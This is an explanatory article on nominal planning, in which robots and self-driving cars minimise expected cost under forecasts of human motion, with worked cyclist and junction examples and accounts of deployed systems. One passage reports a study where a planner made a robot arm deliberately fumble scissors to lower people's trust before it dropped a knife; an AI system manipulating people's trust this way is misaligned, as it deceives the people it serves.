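# Nominal planning: choosing a robot's actions by minimising expected cost under a forecast of human behaviour

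## What it means to plan around people using a forecast

Nominal planning is a method for choosing a robot's actions when people are moving nearby. A forecasting model, usually trained on recordings of human behaviour, predicts where those people will go over the next few seconds. The robot then chooses the plan with the lowest average cost, assuming the forecast is correct. Self-driving cars are the best-known application, but delivery robots on pavements and drones that fly past pedestrians use it too. In engineering, "nominal" means running as expected, with no fault or disturbance. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (Kedia, Dan and Choudhury, 2023) uses the word for this kind of planner and calls it the industry standard.

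A car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. It can squeeze past within its own lane, cross the centre line to pass wide, or stay behind. The best choice depends on what the cyclist does next, which nobody knows yet. Kedia and colleagues use a similar example, and point out that human drivers often give a cyclist room even when this means entering the oncoming lane, although the cyclist will most likely ride straight on.

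### From the camera to the steering wheel

The planner first needs a description of the situation, called the context and written φ. It consists of the recent motion of everyone in the scene, the map and the layout of the road. Perception software builds it from camera and laser scanner data by detecting the cyclist and tracking her from frame to frame. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which perception passes these tracks to a prediction module, which passes predicted trajectories to the planner.

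The prediction module produces the forecast, which is a trajectory. Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019), in *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, define a path as a sequence of positions and a trajectory as a path plus its timing. A cyclist following the kerb at 15 km/h has the same path as one following it at 25 km/h but a different trajectory, and the difference matters to a car that has to get past the cyclist before the next parked van.

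The horizon is how far ahead the trajectory runs. Rudenko and colleagues' survey classes one to two seconds as short-term. On the pedestrian recordings that Kedia and colleagues used, the forecaster predicted the next 4.8 seconds of motion from the previous 3.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 67 metres in 4.8 seconds.

A forecaster can give a single trajectory per person (a point forecast) or a set of possible trajectories, each with a probability (a distribution). Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left. Until the driver signals or starts to turn, the car could do either, and a forecast with only one of these futures leaves out something the planner needs. For the cyclist, a distribution might put 98% on riding straight and 2% on swinging out around a pothole,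 while a point forecast would include only the straight path.

The next step is to define the cost, a number for each combination of a robot trajectory and a human trajectory, where higher is worse. Kedia and colleagues' cost covers safety, the burden on others and deviation from the intended route. Whoever designs the cost has to put a crash, a delay and crossing the centre line on one scale, and there's no neutral way to do that. The figures below are invented for the cyclist scene.

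| Plan | Cyclist rides straight | Cyclist swings out a metre | Cyclist cuts across the whole road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 4 | 200 |
| Wait behind | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For each plan, the planner multiplies the cost under each future by that future's probability and adds up the results to get the expected cost. We leave out the last column for now, assuming that the future it describes almost never happens. With a 2% chance of a swing, passing close has an expected cost of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200, or about 5. Passing wide costs 4 and waiting costs 10, so the car passes wide. If the chance of a swing falls below about 1.5%, passing close has the lowest expected cost.

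The last stage is execution, where a controller turns the chosen trajectory into steering and braking. The car carries out only the first fraction of a second of the plan, then discards the rest, takes in a fresh context and plans again. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a quadcopter that works this way around a person, regenerating its route whenever the forecast of the person's motion changes. Replanning lets the car correct for many forecast errors. If the cyclist starts to drift, the next forecast will begin from the drift, and the car can still move over. Replanning does not help with a swerve that takes less time than the car needs to respond.

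### Where the probabilities come from

The result of that calculation depends on the 2%. Forecasters get such probabilities mostly from maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model to make the recorded human trajectories as probable as possible. In the simplest case, this is just counting. If the cyclist swung out in one of 200 recorded overtakes, the maximum-likelihood estimate for a swing is 0.5%.

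Real forecasters are neural networks that generalise across contexts instead of counting, but the same principle applies. Kedia and colleagues note that leading self-driving forecasters typically train on the squared distance between predicted and observed motion. This is also maximum likelihood if the errors are assumed to follow a bell curve of fixed width. In either case, training doesn't use the cost table, so the one swing among the 200 recordings counts as one recording, however high its cost would have been for a car passing close.

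Researchers mostly grade forecasters by displacement error, the distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of this distance over the forecast horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment. If the cyclist is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 metres from the predicted positions at four successive moments, the ADE is 0.35 metres and the FDE is 0.8 metres. When a forecaster outputs several trajectories, researchers often score only the one closest to what happened, ignoring the probability the forecaster assigned to it.

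Neither score depends on whether the cyclist drifted towards the kerb or towards the car. Drifting towards the kerb is harmless to the car, but drifting towards the car might cause a collision. So a forecaster can have a small displacement error and still be wrong in the direction that matters to the plan.

### Overconfidence, and a fault that looks like it

Suppose the forecaster learned its 0.5% from those 200 recordings, but cyclists on this road actually swing out 2% of the time. Such a sample is plausible, because at a true rate of 2%, about one in eleven sets of 200 independent overtakes would contain at most one swing. With the learned figure, the expected cost of passing close is about 2, so the car passes close. Over many overtakes, the average cost of this plan is about 5.

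Overconfidence here means this gap, where the planner's predicted cost for its chosen plan is lower than the plan's actual average cost. A single overtake can't reveal it, because most close passes will go fine under either figure. An overconfident planner can still choose the right plan. If the true rate were 1%, passing close would cost about 3 on average, which is more than the predicted 2 but less than the 4 for passing wide.

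Overconfidence is a particular problem because the planner picks the plan with the lowest expected cost. The forecaster's error about the swing made the expected cost of passing close too low and left the other plans unaffected, so the planner chose to pass close. An error in the other direction would have made that expected cost too high, and the car would have passed wide or waited. The car would have lost some time, but nobody would have seen a plan turn out worse than predicted, because the car would never have carried out the plan that was misjudged.

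Risk neutrality differs from overconfidence, though the two are easy to confuse after a crash. If cyclists in the example really did swing out 0.5% of the time, the forecast would be exactly right, the average cost would equal the predicted cost of 2, and the car would not be overconfident. It would still pass close and hit the cyclist in one overtake out of 200, because it was built only to minimise average cost.

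Most people would call that planner unacceptable, but more data or a better forecaster would not change what it does, because the fault lies in the cost table or in the use of an average. If the cost of a crash were raised from 200 to 2,000, passing close would have an expected cost of about 11, and the car would go wide. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) warns that this sort of adjustment can quickly turn into "cost function hacking". The paper places expected cost at the risk-neutral end of a scale and the worst case at the extremely risk-averse end, and looks for sensible ways of scoring risk in between. Someone investigating a crash can compare the forecast probabilities with the observed frequencies over many similar situations, and if they match, the forecaster is not to blame.

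### Guarding against every possible motion

The worst-case planner is at the far end of that scale. It ignores probabilities and evaluates each plan by the most damaging thing the cyclist could physically do. In the table, this means taking the highest number in each row, which is 200 for passing close, 200 for passing wide and 10 for waiting. The car waits because 10 is the lowest of these, and it would still wait if that number were 199.

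Reachability analysis computes every position a person or vehicle could physically reach within a given time. That set grows quickly. A cyclist who can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared could move 4 metres to the left in two seconds, which is more than the width of most traffic lanes. Cyclists almost never do this, but a planner that must guard against it has no room to pass. Kedia and colleagues describe the result as a car that stays behind the cyclist perpetually, an example of the frozen robot problem.

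If a worst-case planner's physics are right, the cost it predicts is an upper bound on the actual cost, so it can't be overconfident in the sense above. But it ignores most of what could be known about how people behave. Even *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), which builds on reachability and tests a robot car against worst-case human driving, concedes that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic.

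Much of the work on this subject seeks a middle ground between planning for the worst case and relying on a probabilistic forecast. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, for instance, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) applied reachability analysis jointly to the human and to the robot's changing beliefs about the human. They compared the resulting predictions with the full worst-case set and with an ordinary probabilistic forecast, in simulation and on hardware. They reported robust plans without excessive caution, even when the model of the human was inaccurate. A nominal planner with a perfect forecast would not need such methods, so the need for them depends on how badly it performs with the forecasts that exist.

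### How the practice arose

Acting on a best estimate is a much older idea than robots in traffic. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), a paper on economic policy, traces it to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957. They established the principle of certainty equivalence, which says that under certain conditions one can replace unknown quantities with their expected values without making the decision worse.

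Control engineers took up the same idea for machines whose behaviour they didn't fully know, such as aircraft that fly at many speeds and altitudes. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, sum up the recipe as optimising as if foresight were perfect, then substituting the best estimates for the unknown values. They also record an early caution from Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a good controller has two jobs, to steer the system and to probe it to learn more about it, and that the two can conflict. A nominal planner only steers, so it won't edge out a little to find out whether the cyclist has noticed the car.

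Early forecasts of human motion came from hand-written models. The simplest assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity. The later social force model treats a pedestrian as if her goal pulled her forward while obstacles and other walkers pushed her away. Another family of models assumes that people choose sensible routes to their goals and computes those routes. According to Wang and colleagues, such models work well where the layout is fixed and behaviour is routine, but poorly in places like crowded roundabouts.

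Meanwhile, separate forecasting modules had become normal in self-driving. Wang and colleagues date splitting the software into stand-alone parts to the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Splitting it this way made it easy to replace a hand-made forecaster with a learned one without changing the planner. By 2019 Rudenko and colleagues were reporting a steep rise in papers on methods that learn motion patterns from data, and in 2025 Wang and colleagues found that deep learning dominated the large benchmarks.

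It is harder to establish whether nominal planning is the industry standard. Kedia and colleagues say it is, but they don't support the claim with a survey of companies. *Pixel State Value Network for Combined Prediction and Planning in Interactive Environments* (2023) similarly describes automated driving as perception, prediction, planning and control in sequence, but this doesn't prove that the planner minimises a plain expected cost. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Waymo's system as modular and Tesla's prediction as end-to-end (one network trained from camera images onwards), but they acknowledge that outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms run in commercial vehicles.

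Some end-to-end systems produce no explicit forecast, so the definition of a nominal planner doesn't fit them neatly. Researchers still work on planning with a learned forecast. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a controller that plans over a finite horizon at each time step and draws the other road users' motion from a learned model, although that motion also depends on what the car is about to do.

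## Building the planner step by step

Whether a system counts as a nominal planner depends on what it minimises. Kedia and colleagues express this as two optimisation problems, one for the forecaster and one for the planner.

### The forecaster and the planner in symbols

The robot's trajectory is ξ_R = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …, s_T, a_T), where s_t is the robot's state at step t, such as its position and speed, a_t is the action it takes at that step, and T is the number of steps in the horizon. The trajectory ξ_H is the same kind of sequence for all the people in the scene together. The cost of a pair of trajectories, like an entry in the cyclist table, is c(ξ_R, ξ_H), and φ is the context, as before.

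The forecaster is a model P_θ(ξ_H | φ), which gives the probability of each human trajectory in context φ. The θ stands for everything that training can adjust, usually the weights of a neural network. Maximum-likelihood training solves

max over θ of E[ log P_θ(ξ_H | φ) ]

where E is the average over recorded pairs of a context and the human trajectory that followed it. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute and peaks at the same θ. For the cyclist who swung out in one of 200 overtakes, θ is a single probability p and the sum is log p + 199 log(1 − p). It is highest at p = 1/200, the same answer as counting.

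The nominal planner is a second model, P_ψ(ξ_R | ξ_H, φ), with its own adjustable weights ψ. It solves

min over ψ of E[ c(ξ̂_R, ξ̂_H) ]

The hats mark trajectories that the models generate, as opposed to recorded ones. The average runs over contexts φ, over forecasts ξ̂_H drawn from P_θ(· | φ), and over plans ξ̂_R drawn from P_ψ(· | ξ̂_H, φ). Kedia and colleagues ultimately want a planner that performs as well with real people as the recorded human did. The nominal planner replaces those real people with draws from the forecaster, so a small forecasting error can lead to a high-cost plan.

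In this version, the weights ψ come from training on many contexts in advance. Many planners have no ψ and search for a new ξ_R each time they run. They are still nominal planners if they score every candidate assuming the forecast is right.

### Three costs that look alike

"Minimise the cost under the forecast" can mean three different calculations, and papers don't always make clear which one they use.

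- The point-forecast cost is min over ξ_R of c(ξ_R, ξ̄_H), where ξ̄_H is one predicted trajectory per person.
- The single-plan cost is min over ξ_R of E[ c(ξ_R, ξ_H) ]. The planner commits to one plan and averages its cost over all the predicted futures.
- The plan-per-future cost is E[ min over ξ_R of c(ξ_R, ξ_H) ]. The planner makes the best plan for each predicted future separately, then averages the costs of those plans.

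The single-plan and plan-per-future costs differ only in the order of averaging and minimising, but their values are very different. In the cyclist example, the cyclist has a 98% chance of riding straight and a 2% chance of swinging out a metre, and the forecast is exactly right.

| Calculation | What the car does | Predicted cost | Actual average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point forecast (rides straight) | Passes close | 1 | 4.98 |
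| Single plan | Passes wide | 4 | 4 |
| Plan per future | Passes close for a "straight" forecast, wide for a "swing" forecast | 1.06 | 4.96 |

The plan-per-future cost is never higher than the single-plan cost. In any given future, the best plan for that future costs no more than any other plan. Averaging over futures preserves this inequality, so the plan-per-future cost is at most the average cost of any single plan, including the one with the lowest average. The two costs are equal only if a single plan is best in every future with nonzero probability.

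The gap in the example is 4 − 1.06, or 2.94. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, because it is what the car would gain on average by learning the cyclist's move before choosing its own. A real car doesn't learn this in time. It can plan for a forecast drawn from the distribution, but the cyclist's actual move is a separate draw. The planner in the last row therefore predicts a cost of 1.06 but averages 4.96, so it is overconfident even though its forecaster is perfect.

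The 2023 definition of the nominal planner, read literally, has this problem because P_ψ takes the sampled forecast ξ̂_H as an input and its plan is then evaluated against that same ξ̂_H. A sufficiently flexible planner trained this way will learn the best plan for each sampled future, so the training objective falls to the plan-per-future cost. To get the single-plan cost, the planner would have to choose its plan based on φ alone, or on the whole set of forecasts at once.

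In the experiments, all three costs are the same because the forecast contains only one future. Kedia and colleagues started from Trajectron++, a forecaster that can output many futures, then restricted it to a distribution with one peak and used the mean. They also trained the nominal planner by likelihood to reproduce the recorded motion, and used the collision cost only for the planner they propose in its place. The nominal planner in these results is therefore closer to a second forecaster than to a planner that minimises a cost. On the pedestrian recordings, it has the same displacement errors as the forecaster, 0.387 metres on average and 0.947 metres at the end of the horizon.

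### Choosing where the forecast comes from

A constant-velocity forecaster extends each person's current velocity in a straight line. It needs no training data and almost no computation, so it is probably a good starting point for a planner. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which it came close to learned forecasters on standard benchmarks. The study tested five forecast sources in the same planner, on robots that crossed a 3.5-metre square while two people carried blocks around it. One source ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, one assumed constant velocity, one was a learned network, and one modelled people as cooperative planners. Forecasts with lower displacement error did not make the people and the robot more productive together.

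A learned network can pick up patterns that a straight-line forecast misses, such as people walking around each other. This study uses the Human Scene Transformer, which predicts the motion of all the people and the robot jointly. But a network's performance also depends on where its training data came from. Surprisingly, participants in pilot runs preferred the robot when the network had been trained on a standard set of pedestrian recordings rather than on recordings made by a robot.

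A third option is to model the person as someone pursuing a goal. The designer lists what a driver might care about, such as making progress, staying in lane and not hitting anyone, and then fits the weight of each item to recorded driving. The forecast is the motion that scores best under those weights. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared this with a plain neural network in a simulated merge, where two trucks blocked the lanes ahead and the robot car had to move in front of another driver. Both models began with data from a driver alone on the road. With the goal-based model, the robot merged in front from the start, because collision avoidance was already built into the model. With the network, it did as well only after about ten times as much data, and only when the data included examples of the right merge, which a real developer might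 not have.

One objection to goal-based models is that real people don't optimise a tidy list of preferences. Swamy and colleagues tested the effect of this by changing the simulated driver in eight ways, including giving him blind spots, a shorter planning horizon, and a wish to stay ahead of the robot. The network mostly caught up with the goal-based model but never outperformed it. This is weaker support for goal-based models than it seems, because the result was partly luck. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, and this error happened to cancel out the planner's short horizon. Swamy and colleagues also tested only simulated humans, and they expect the network to do better in general, given enough suitable data.

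A language model can also predict what a person would do. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) used predictions from a version of GPT-3.5 and a smaller open model in a planner. In one task, a robot arm passed dirty utensils to a person but would always drop the knife. The planner therefore made the arm fumble the scissors to lower people's trust before it reached the knife. In a study with 65 participants, who watched the robot on video, 28% then let it pass the knife, compared with 64% when the planner ignored trust.

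The same models failed at geometry. Zhang and Soh picked out 56 scenes where a cleaning robot clearly intruded on someone's personal space, and both models classified all 56 as non-intrusions. Prompting the larger model to reason step by step raised its score to 15 correct. Those models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Speed is a more lasting worry. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that models which write out their reasoning token by token can have long and unpredictable response times. Such delays matter much more in a car travelling at 50 km/h than in a robot handing someone a spatula.

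### One trajectory, several, or samples

The form of the forecast limits which of the three costs the planner can compute. With one trajectory per person, it can compute only the point-forecast cost. Stratton and colleagues' planner uses this cost even with the learned network, which outputs 20 possible joint futures. They sampled one trajectory from the most likely of the 20 and dropped the others. This kept the comparison between forecasters fair, but the study doesn't test what a planner could do with the full distribution.

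A planner needs either a list of futures with their probabilities or a batch of random samples to compute the single-plan cost. Samples are simpler and work with almost any forecaster, but they handle rare events badly. If the cyclist has a 2% chance of swinging out and the planner draws 20 samples, there is about a two-in-three chance that none contains a swing. The car then computes a cost of 1 for passing close, and passes close. If one sample contains a swing, the estimated chance jumps to 5% and the car goes wide. So the car's behaviour depends on the draw, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. A short list of distinct futures with explicit probabilities avoids this, provided the list includes the swing.

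When a scene contains several people, the designer also has to choose whether to forecast them separately or jointly. Suppose two pedestrians are approaching the same doorway, and each has a 50% chance of going first. Combining separate forecasts gives four futures, including an impossible one in which both go first. A joint forecast can exclude that future.

### Writing the cost

Kedia and colleagues take their obstacle cost from CHOMP, an older method for planning robot motion. Let d be the distance between robot and person at one time step, negative if they overlap, and let ε be the clearance the designer wants.

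| Distance | Cost at that step |
| --- | --- |
| d at least ε | 0 |
| d between 0 and ε | (d − ε)² / (2ε) |
| d below 0 | ε/2 − d |

With ε set to one metre, the cost is 0.125 at a gap of half a metre, 0.5 at contact and 0.7 at an overlap of 20 centimetres. The pieces join without a jump in value or slope, so an optimiser that follows slopes can always find which way to adjust the plan. A score that only recorded whether there was a collision would be flat almost everywhere, leaving the optimiser no slope to follow.

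The planner adds this cost up over all steps, and for several people it counts only the person whose trajectory gives the highest cost. Squeezing between two people therefore adds no more cost than passing the nearer of them. The cost also has no term for speed, so a robot that rushes past someone gets a lower total than one that creeps past at the same distance, because it spends fewer steps inside the clearance. This may not matter much for slow robots among pedestrians, but a car would need a term for speed or for the severity of an impact.

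An obstacle cost can't be the whole cost either, since a robot that never moves towards anyone would score perfectly. Stratton and colleagues add up three terms at each step:

J = a_g · J_g + a_d · J_d + a_o · J_o

J_g is the squared distance from the robot to its goal. J_d is the sum of the squared intrusions into each person's personal space. J_o is 1 if any part of the robot is outside the workspace and 0 otherwise. The weights a_g, a_d and a_o set the trade-off between making progress, intruding on people and leaving the workspace.

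Because this sum uses the squared distance to the goal, a robot with fixed weights will accept more intrusion for the same progress when it is farther away. At its top speed of 0.3 metres per second, their robot covers 12 centimetres in one 0.4-second step. That step lowers the squared distance by about 0.71 when the robot is three metres from the goal, but by only about 0.11 when it is half a metre away, so the robot will accept almost seven times as much intrusion at the longer distance. A designer who tunes the weights on short trips could therefore find that the robot intrudes more than expected on long ones.

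Instead of choosing weights by hand, designers can learn the cost from good drivers. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how the self-driving lorry company Aurora does this. The company fits a function that scores each possible trajectory in its context, so that the trajectories expert drivers chose are the most probable. Where expert driving is missing or uninformative, people label the results of virtual tests instead. Aurora still writes some rules by hand, mostly for very rare situations such as a vehicle coming the wrong way up a motorway, because few experts have encountered them and learning from data is weakest there.

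### Searching for the plan

Once the cost is defined, the planner has to find a plan that makes it low. Swamy and colleagues used a gradient method, which improves a starting plan in small steps. It is fast, but it stops at the nearest local minimum of the cost. If the starting plan passes the cyclist on the left, the method will refine that pass without ever evaluating a plan that waits.

Stratton and colleagues used model predictive path integral control (MPPI). At each cycle, it generates 2,000 random variations on the current plan, simulates where each would take the robot, computes their costs, and averages the variations, giving far more weight to the low-cost ones. MPPI doesn't need the slope of the cost function, so it can handle a cost with jumps, like their boundary term. It does need a lot of computation, although the 2,000 simulations can run in parallel on a graphics processor.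 If the planner averages over 20 futures instead of using one, comparing the robot with people takes 20 times as much computation.

On roads, several developers first generate a limited set of sensible trajectories and then rank them. Bagnell describes this approach at Aurora, where the proposals include only motions that a truck could physically carry out. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving company Motional, uses a tree search to find safe candidates and a learned score to pick the most human-like one, and reports tests in both simulation and real driving. Ranking makes a planner easier to inspect, since an engineer can look at the options and their scores, but the planner can't choose a manoeuvre that wasn't proposed.

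### Horizon, replanning rate and the loop

The horizon should be long enough for the robot to come to a full stop within it. A car at 64 km/h (40 mph) that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about four and a half seconds to stop. A planner with a three-second horizon could choose a plan that makes a collision unavoidable, because the collision lies beyond the last step it checks. But forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, and every extra step takes more computation. Stratton and colleagues used 4.8 seconds, in 12 steps of 0.4 seconds. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* reports that the robotaxis of Zoox, which Amazon owns, predict up to about eight seconds ahead and make new predictions every tenth of a second.

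The planner can also miss collisions at speed if the steps are too long. In 0.4 seconds a car at 50 km/h moves 5.6 metres, more than the length of most cars. If the planner compares positions only at the steps, two vehicles can pass through each other between steps without adding to the cost.

How often the robot can replan depends largely on the forecaster. Stratton and colleagues' loop ran 50 times a second with the simple forecasts, 20 times with the learned network, and 8 times with the cooperative model. At 8 times a second, their slow robot moves less than 4 centimetres between plans, while a car at 50 km/h would move 1.7 metres.

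The whole loop fits in a few lines. This version uses the single-plan cost.

```
repeat every Δt seconds:
    φ ← recent tracks of everyone, map, robot's own state
    futures ← forecaster(φ)            # pairs (ξ_H, probability p)
    plans ← candidate trajectories the robot can carry out
    for each ξ_R in plans:
        J(ξ_R) ← sum of p · c(ξ_R, ξ_H) over all futures
    best ← the ξ_R with the lowest J
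    carry out best for Δt seconds, discard the rest
```

If the forecaster returns only one future, with p = 1, the same loop minimises the point-forecast cost.

Replanning corrects a forecasting error only if new observations reveal it, as when the cyclist starts to drift. A forecaster that puts the chance of a swing at 0.5% when it is really 2% will repeat that error in the next cycle, so replanning ten times a second doesn't correct it. Replanning can also make the robot switch back and forth between two plans with nearly equal expected costs, because small changes in the forecast can change which one is lower. Designers therefore often add a penalty for switching plans.

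Replanning also cannot undo a commitment. While the car is still 30 metres behind the cyclist, it can choose any of the three plans. Once it is level with her and a metre away, it can no longer pass wide, and braking keeps it beside her for longer. A new forecast at that moment will be accurate but will help very little. Zoox described a case of this in a 2025 recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Above 40 mph, its cars could predict too confidently that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would continue into their lane. If the vehicle stopped instead, a Zoox car that had planned its path around the prediction might not be able to respond in time.

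### How far deployed systems still separate the two steps

Zoox's public description is close to the textbook arrangement. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own text reposted by CleanTechnica, lists localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control as five integrated software functions. According to Amazon Science, the planner receives weighted predictions, as the single-plan cost requires. Neither account gives the formula the planner minimises. Zoox may also be separating prediction from planning less strictly. Its job notice for a *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* describes developing learned models that generate the car's own trajectories, and mentions the "tight integration" of prediction and planning.

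Waymo has moved further from it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component, the World Decoder, that both predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Tsui's company slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show driving actions and predictions of other agents as parallel outputs of that decoder. Training signals run through the entire network, so its forecasts don't have to come from likelihood training alone. Waymo also trains its driver by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties in simulation. A driver that earns the best average reward over many simulated trips has in effect minimised an expected cost, but the average is over the behaviour of simulated road users during training. Waymo doesn't say whether the car also averages over its own predictions while it drives.

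Aurora is somewhere in between. The scoring function that Bagnell describes takes the context and a candidate trajectory, with no separate input for what other people will do, so any averaging over futures could happen inside the learned score. But the company also keeps explicit predictions of other drivers' actions. Aurora's *AI Transparency*, also from 2024, explains that engineers use them to trace a failure to its source, such as a wrong prediction that another car would run a red light. Aurora (2025), a patent publication, describes one module that generates the candidate trajectories and the forecasts of other road users together, and a ranker that then uses both, though this may not be the design that runs in the trucks.

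Tesla has gone furthest, at least by its own description. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, contrasted its single network with rivals' separate perception, planning and control. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that Tesla dropped the modular approach because "codifying human values was really difficult". That difficulty lies in writing the cost, so it would remain even with a perfect forecaster.

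The term "end-to-end" can be misleading here. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that it describes how a network is trained, not how it is built, and that a system with separate modules can also be trained this way. These accounts suggest that deployed systems still commonly forecast other road users' behaviour, but a stand-alone forecaster that passes its output to a separate planner is only one of several designs. In 2023 it was plausible to call a likelihood-trained forecaster with a nominal planner the industry standard. That claim is too strong for 2026, and public documents don't establish how many companies still use this design.

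Zoox and Waymo both add a separate check on the finished plan, which the formal definition lacks. Waymo's onboard validation layer verifies the trajectories its learned model produces. Zoox's collision checker has its own perception and algorithms and can intervene if it finds the planned trajectory unsafe. A checker with its own perception can catch a plan that scored well only because the main system misperceived the scene.

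## Planning for one predicted future when several are possible

A planner that uses a point forecast considers only one future. Some of the resulting loss would remain even if the forecaster's distribution were exactly right, so that a future given a 10% probability happened one time in ten. The planner can reduce that distribution to its mean or to its most likely trajectory, and the two choices lead to different errors.

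### When acting on the mean loses nothing

Certainty equivalence, the principle that Simon and Theil established in the 1950s, gives conditions under which a planner can safely use the mean. The dynamics must be linear, which means that the next state has the form

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + w_t

where x_t is the state at step t, u_t is the control (such as acceleration), A and B are fixed matrices, and w_t is random noise. The noise must be additive, so its size can't depend on what the robot does. The cost must be quadratic, meaning that it adds up squared states and squared controls. The best control is then the one the robot would choose if every w_t equalled its mean.

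A single step shows why. If r is the robot's position and h is the person's, then

E[(r − h)²] = (r − E[h])² + Var(h)

The plan can change only the first term, and that term is smallest when the robot aims for the mean. Suppose a robot carrying a traveller's suitcase tries to stay level with her, and in a few seconds she will be either 10 or 12 metres along the platform, with equal probability. Aiming for 11 metres gives a cost of 1 in both cases. Aiming for 10 gives a cost of 0 or 4, for an average of 2.

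However, because the planner uses only the mean, it predicts a cost of 0 when the real average is 1. It underestimates the average cost by exactly the variance. This does no harm here, because certainty equivalence guarantees the right plan, though not the right predicted cost.

Operations researchers have looked for similar conditions in linear programs. Madansky's 1960 paper *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* gives bounds on the costs and conditions under which replacing a random requirement with its expected value leaves the expected cost unchanged. Birge's *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs* covers decisions made over time and shows when a simple deterministic method finds the same optimal controls as a stochastic one.

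### Why the mean fails for collisions

Collision costs are far from quadratic. The cost is about the same whether the robot passes a pedestrian at two metres or ten, but it climbs steeply once the robot gets within arm's reach. The cost at the pedestrian's average position can therefore be very different from the average cost over her possible positions.

For example, a pedestrian may be walking towards a narrow delivery robot on a wide pavement. She is equally likely to pass one metre to its left or one metre to its right, and the robot fits through the gap between these two paths. The planner assigns a cost of 100 to a collision and a cost of 1 to a detour of one metre.

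| Robot's plan | She passes on the left | She passes on the right | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep straight on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 m left | 101 | 1 | 51 |
| Move 1 m right | 1 | 101 | 51 |

The mean of her two paths runs down the middle of the gap, straight at the robot, although she would never walk there. A planner that uses the mean predicts a collision if the robot keeps straight on, so it moves the robot aside. It predicts a cost of 1 for moving aside, but the average cost is 51, and keeping straight on would have cost 0.

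The usual ways of training and scoring forecasters don't discourage predicting the middle of two possible paths. Predicting one of the paths gives a squared error of 0 or 4, which averages 2, while predicting the middle always gives 1, so training on squared error favours the middle. Average displacement error doesn't discourage it either, because every forecast between the two paths, including the paths themselves, is wrong by one metre on average. A distribution restricted to a single bell-shaped peak has the same problem, because the best fit to two separate groups of trajectories puts the peak between them.

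The figure of 51 assumes that the robot can't correct itself in time. If it replans while the pedestrian is still some way off, her path will start to lean to one side, the forecast mean will shift the same way, and the robot can move back. The only harm is then an unnecessary swerve, which may confuse the pedestrian.

### Why the most likely future fails

The most likely trajectory is at least one the person might take, but the planner does not account for anything else she might do, however bad the result would be.

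A robot car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car will yield with probability 0.9. A collision has a cost of 100 and waiting has a cost of 5. The robot car can also edge forward, at a cost of 1, which gives it time to see whether the other car is slowing before it commits to the turn.

| Plan | Other car yields (90%) | Other car keeps coming (10%) | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
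| Go | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Edge forward, then go or wait | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

A planner that considers only the most likely future, in which the other car yields, chooses to go. It predicts a cost of 0, but the expected cost of going is 10. It would make the same choice if the chance of yielding were 51% or if a collision cost a million, because its cost calculation uses neither number. A planner that averages over both futures but has to commit now compares an expected cost of 10 for going with 5 for waiting, so it waits.

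Edging forward has an average cost of 1.5, less than a third of the cost of waiting. It is a contingency plan, which branches on what the robot will observe later. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) formally distinguish an ordinary planner, which outputs a sequence of actions that depends only on time, from a contingency planner, which outputs a policy that depends on time and on what the robot has seen. In their example of the same left turn, the best fixed sequence keeps the robot outside the junction until the other car has gone, because no fixed path across is safe for both of the other driver's choices. The best contingency plan enters the junction, then turns or waits depending on what the robot sees.

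With these costs, edging forward is the best of the three plans when the chance that the other car keeps coming is between about 1% and 80%. Below that range, going immediately is best, and above it, waiting is best.

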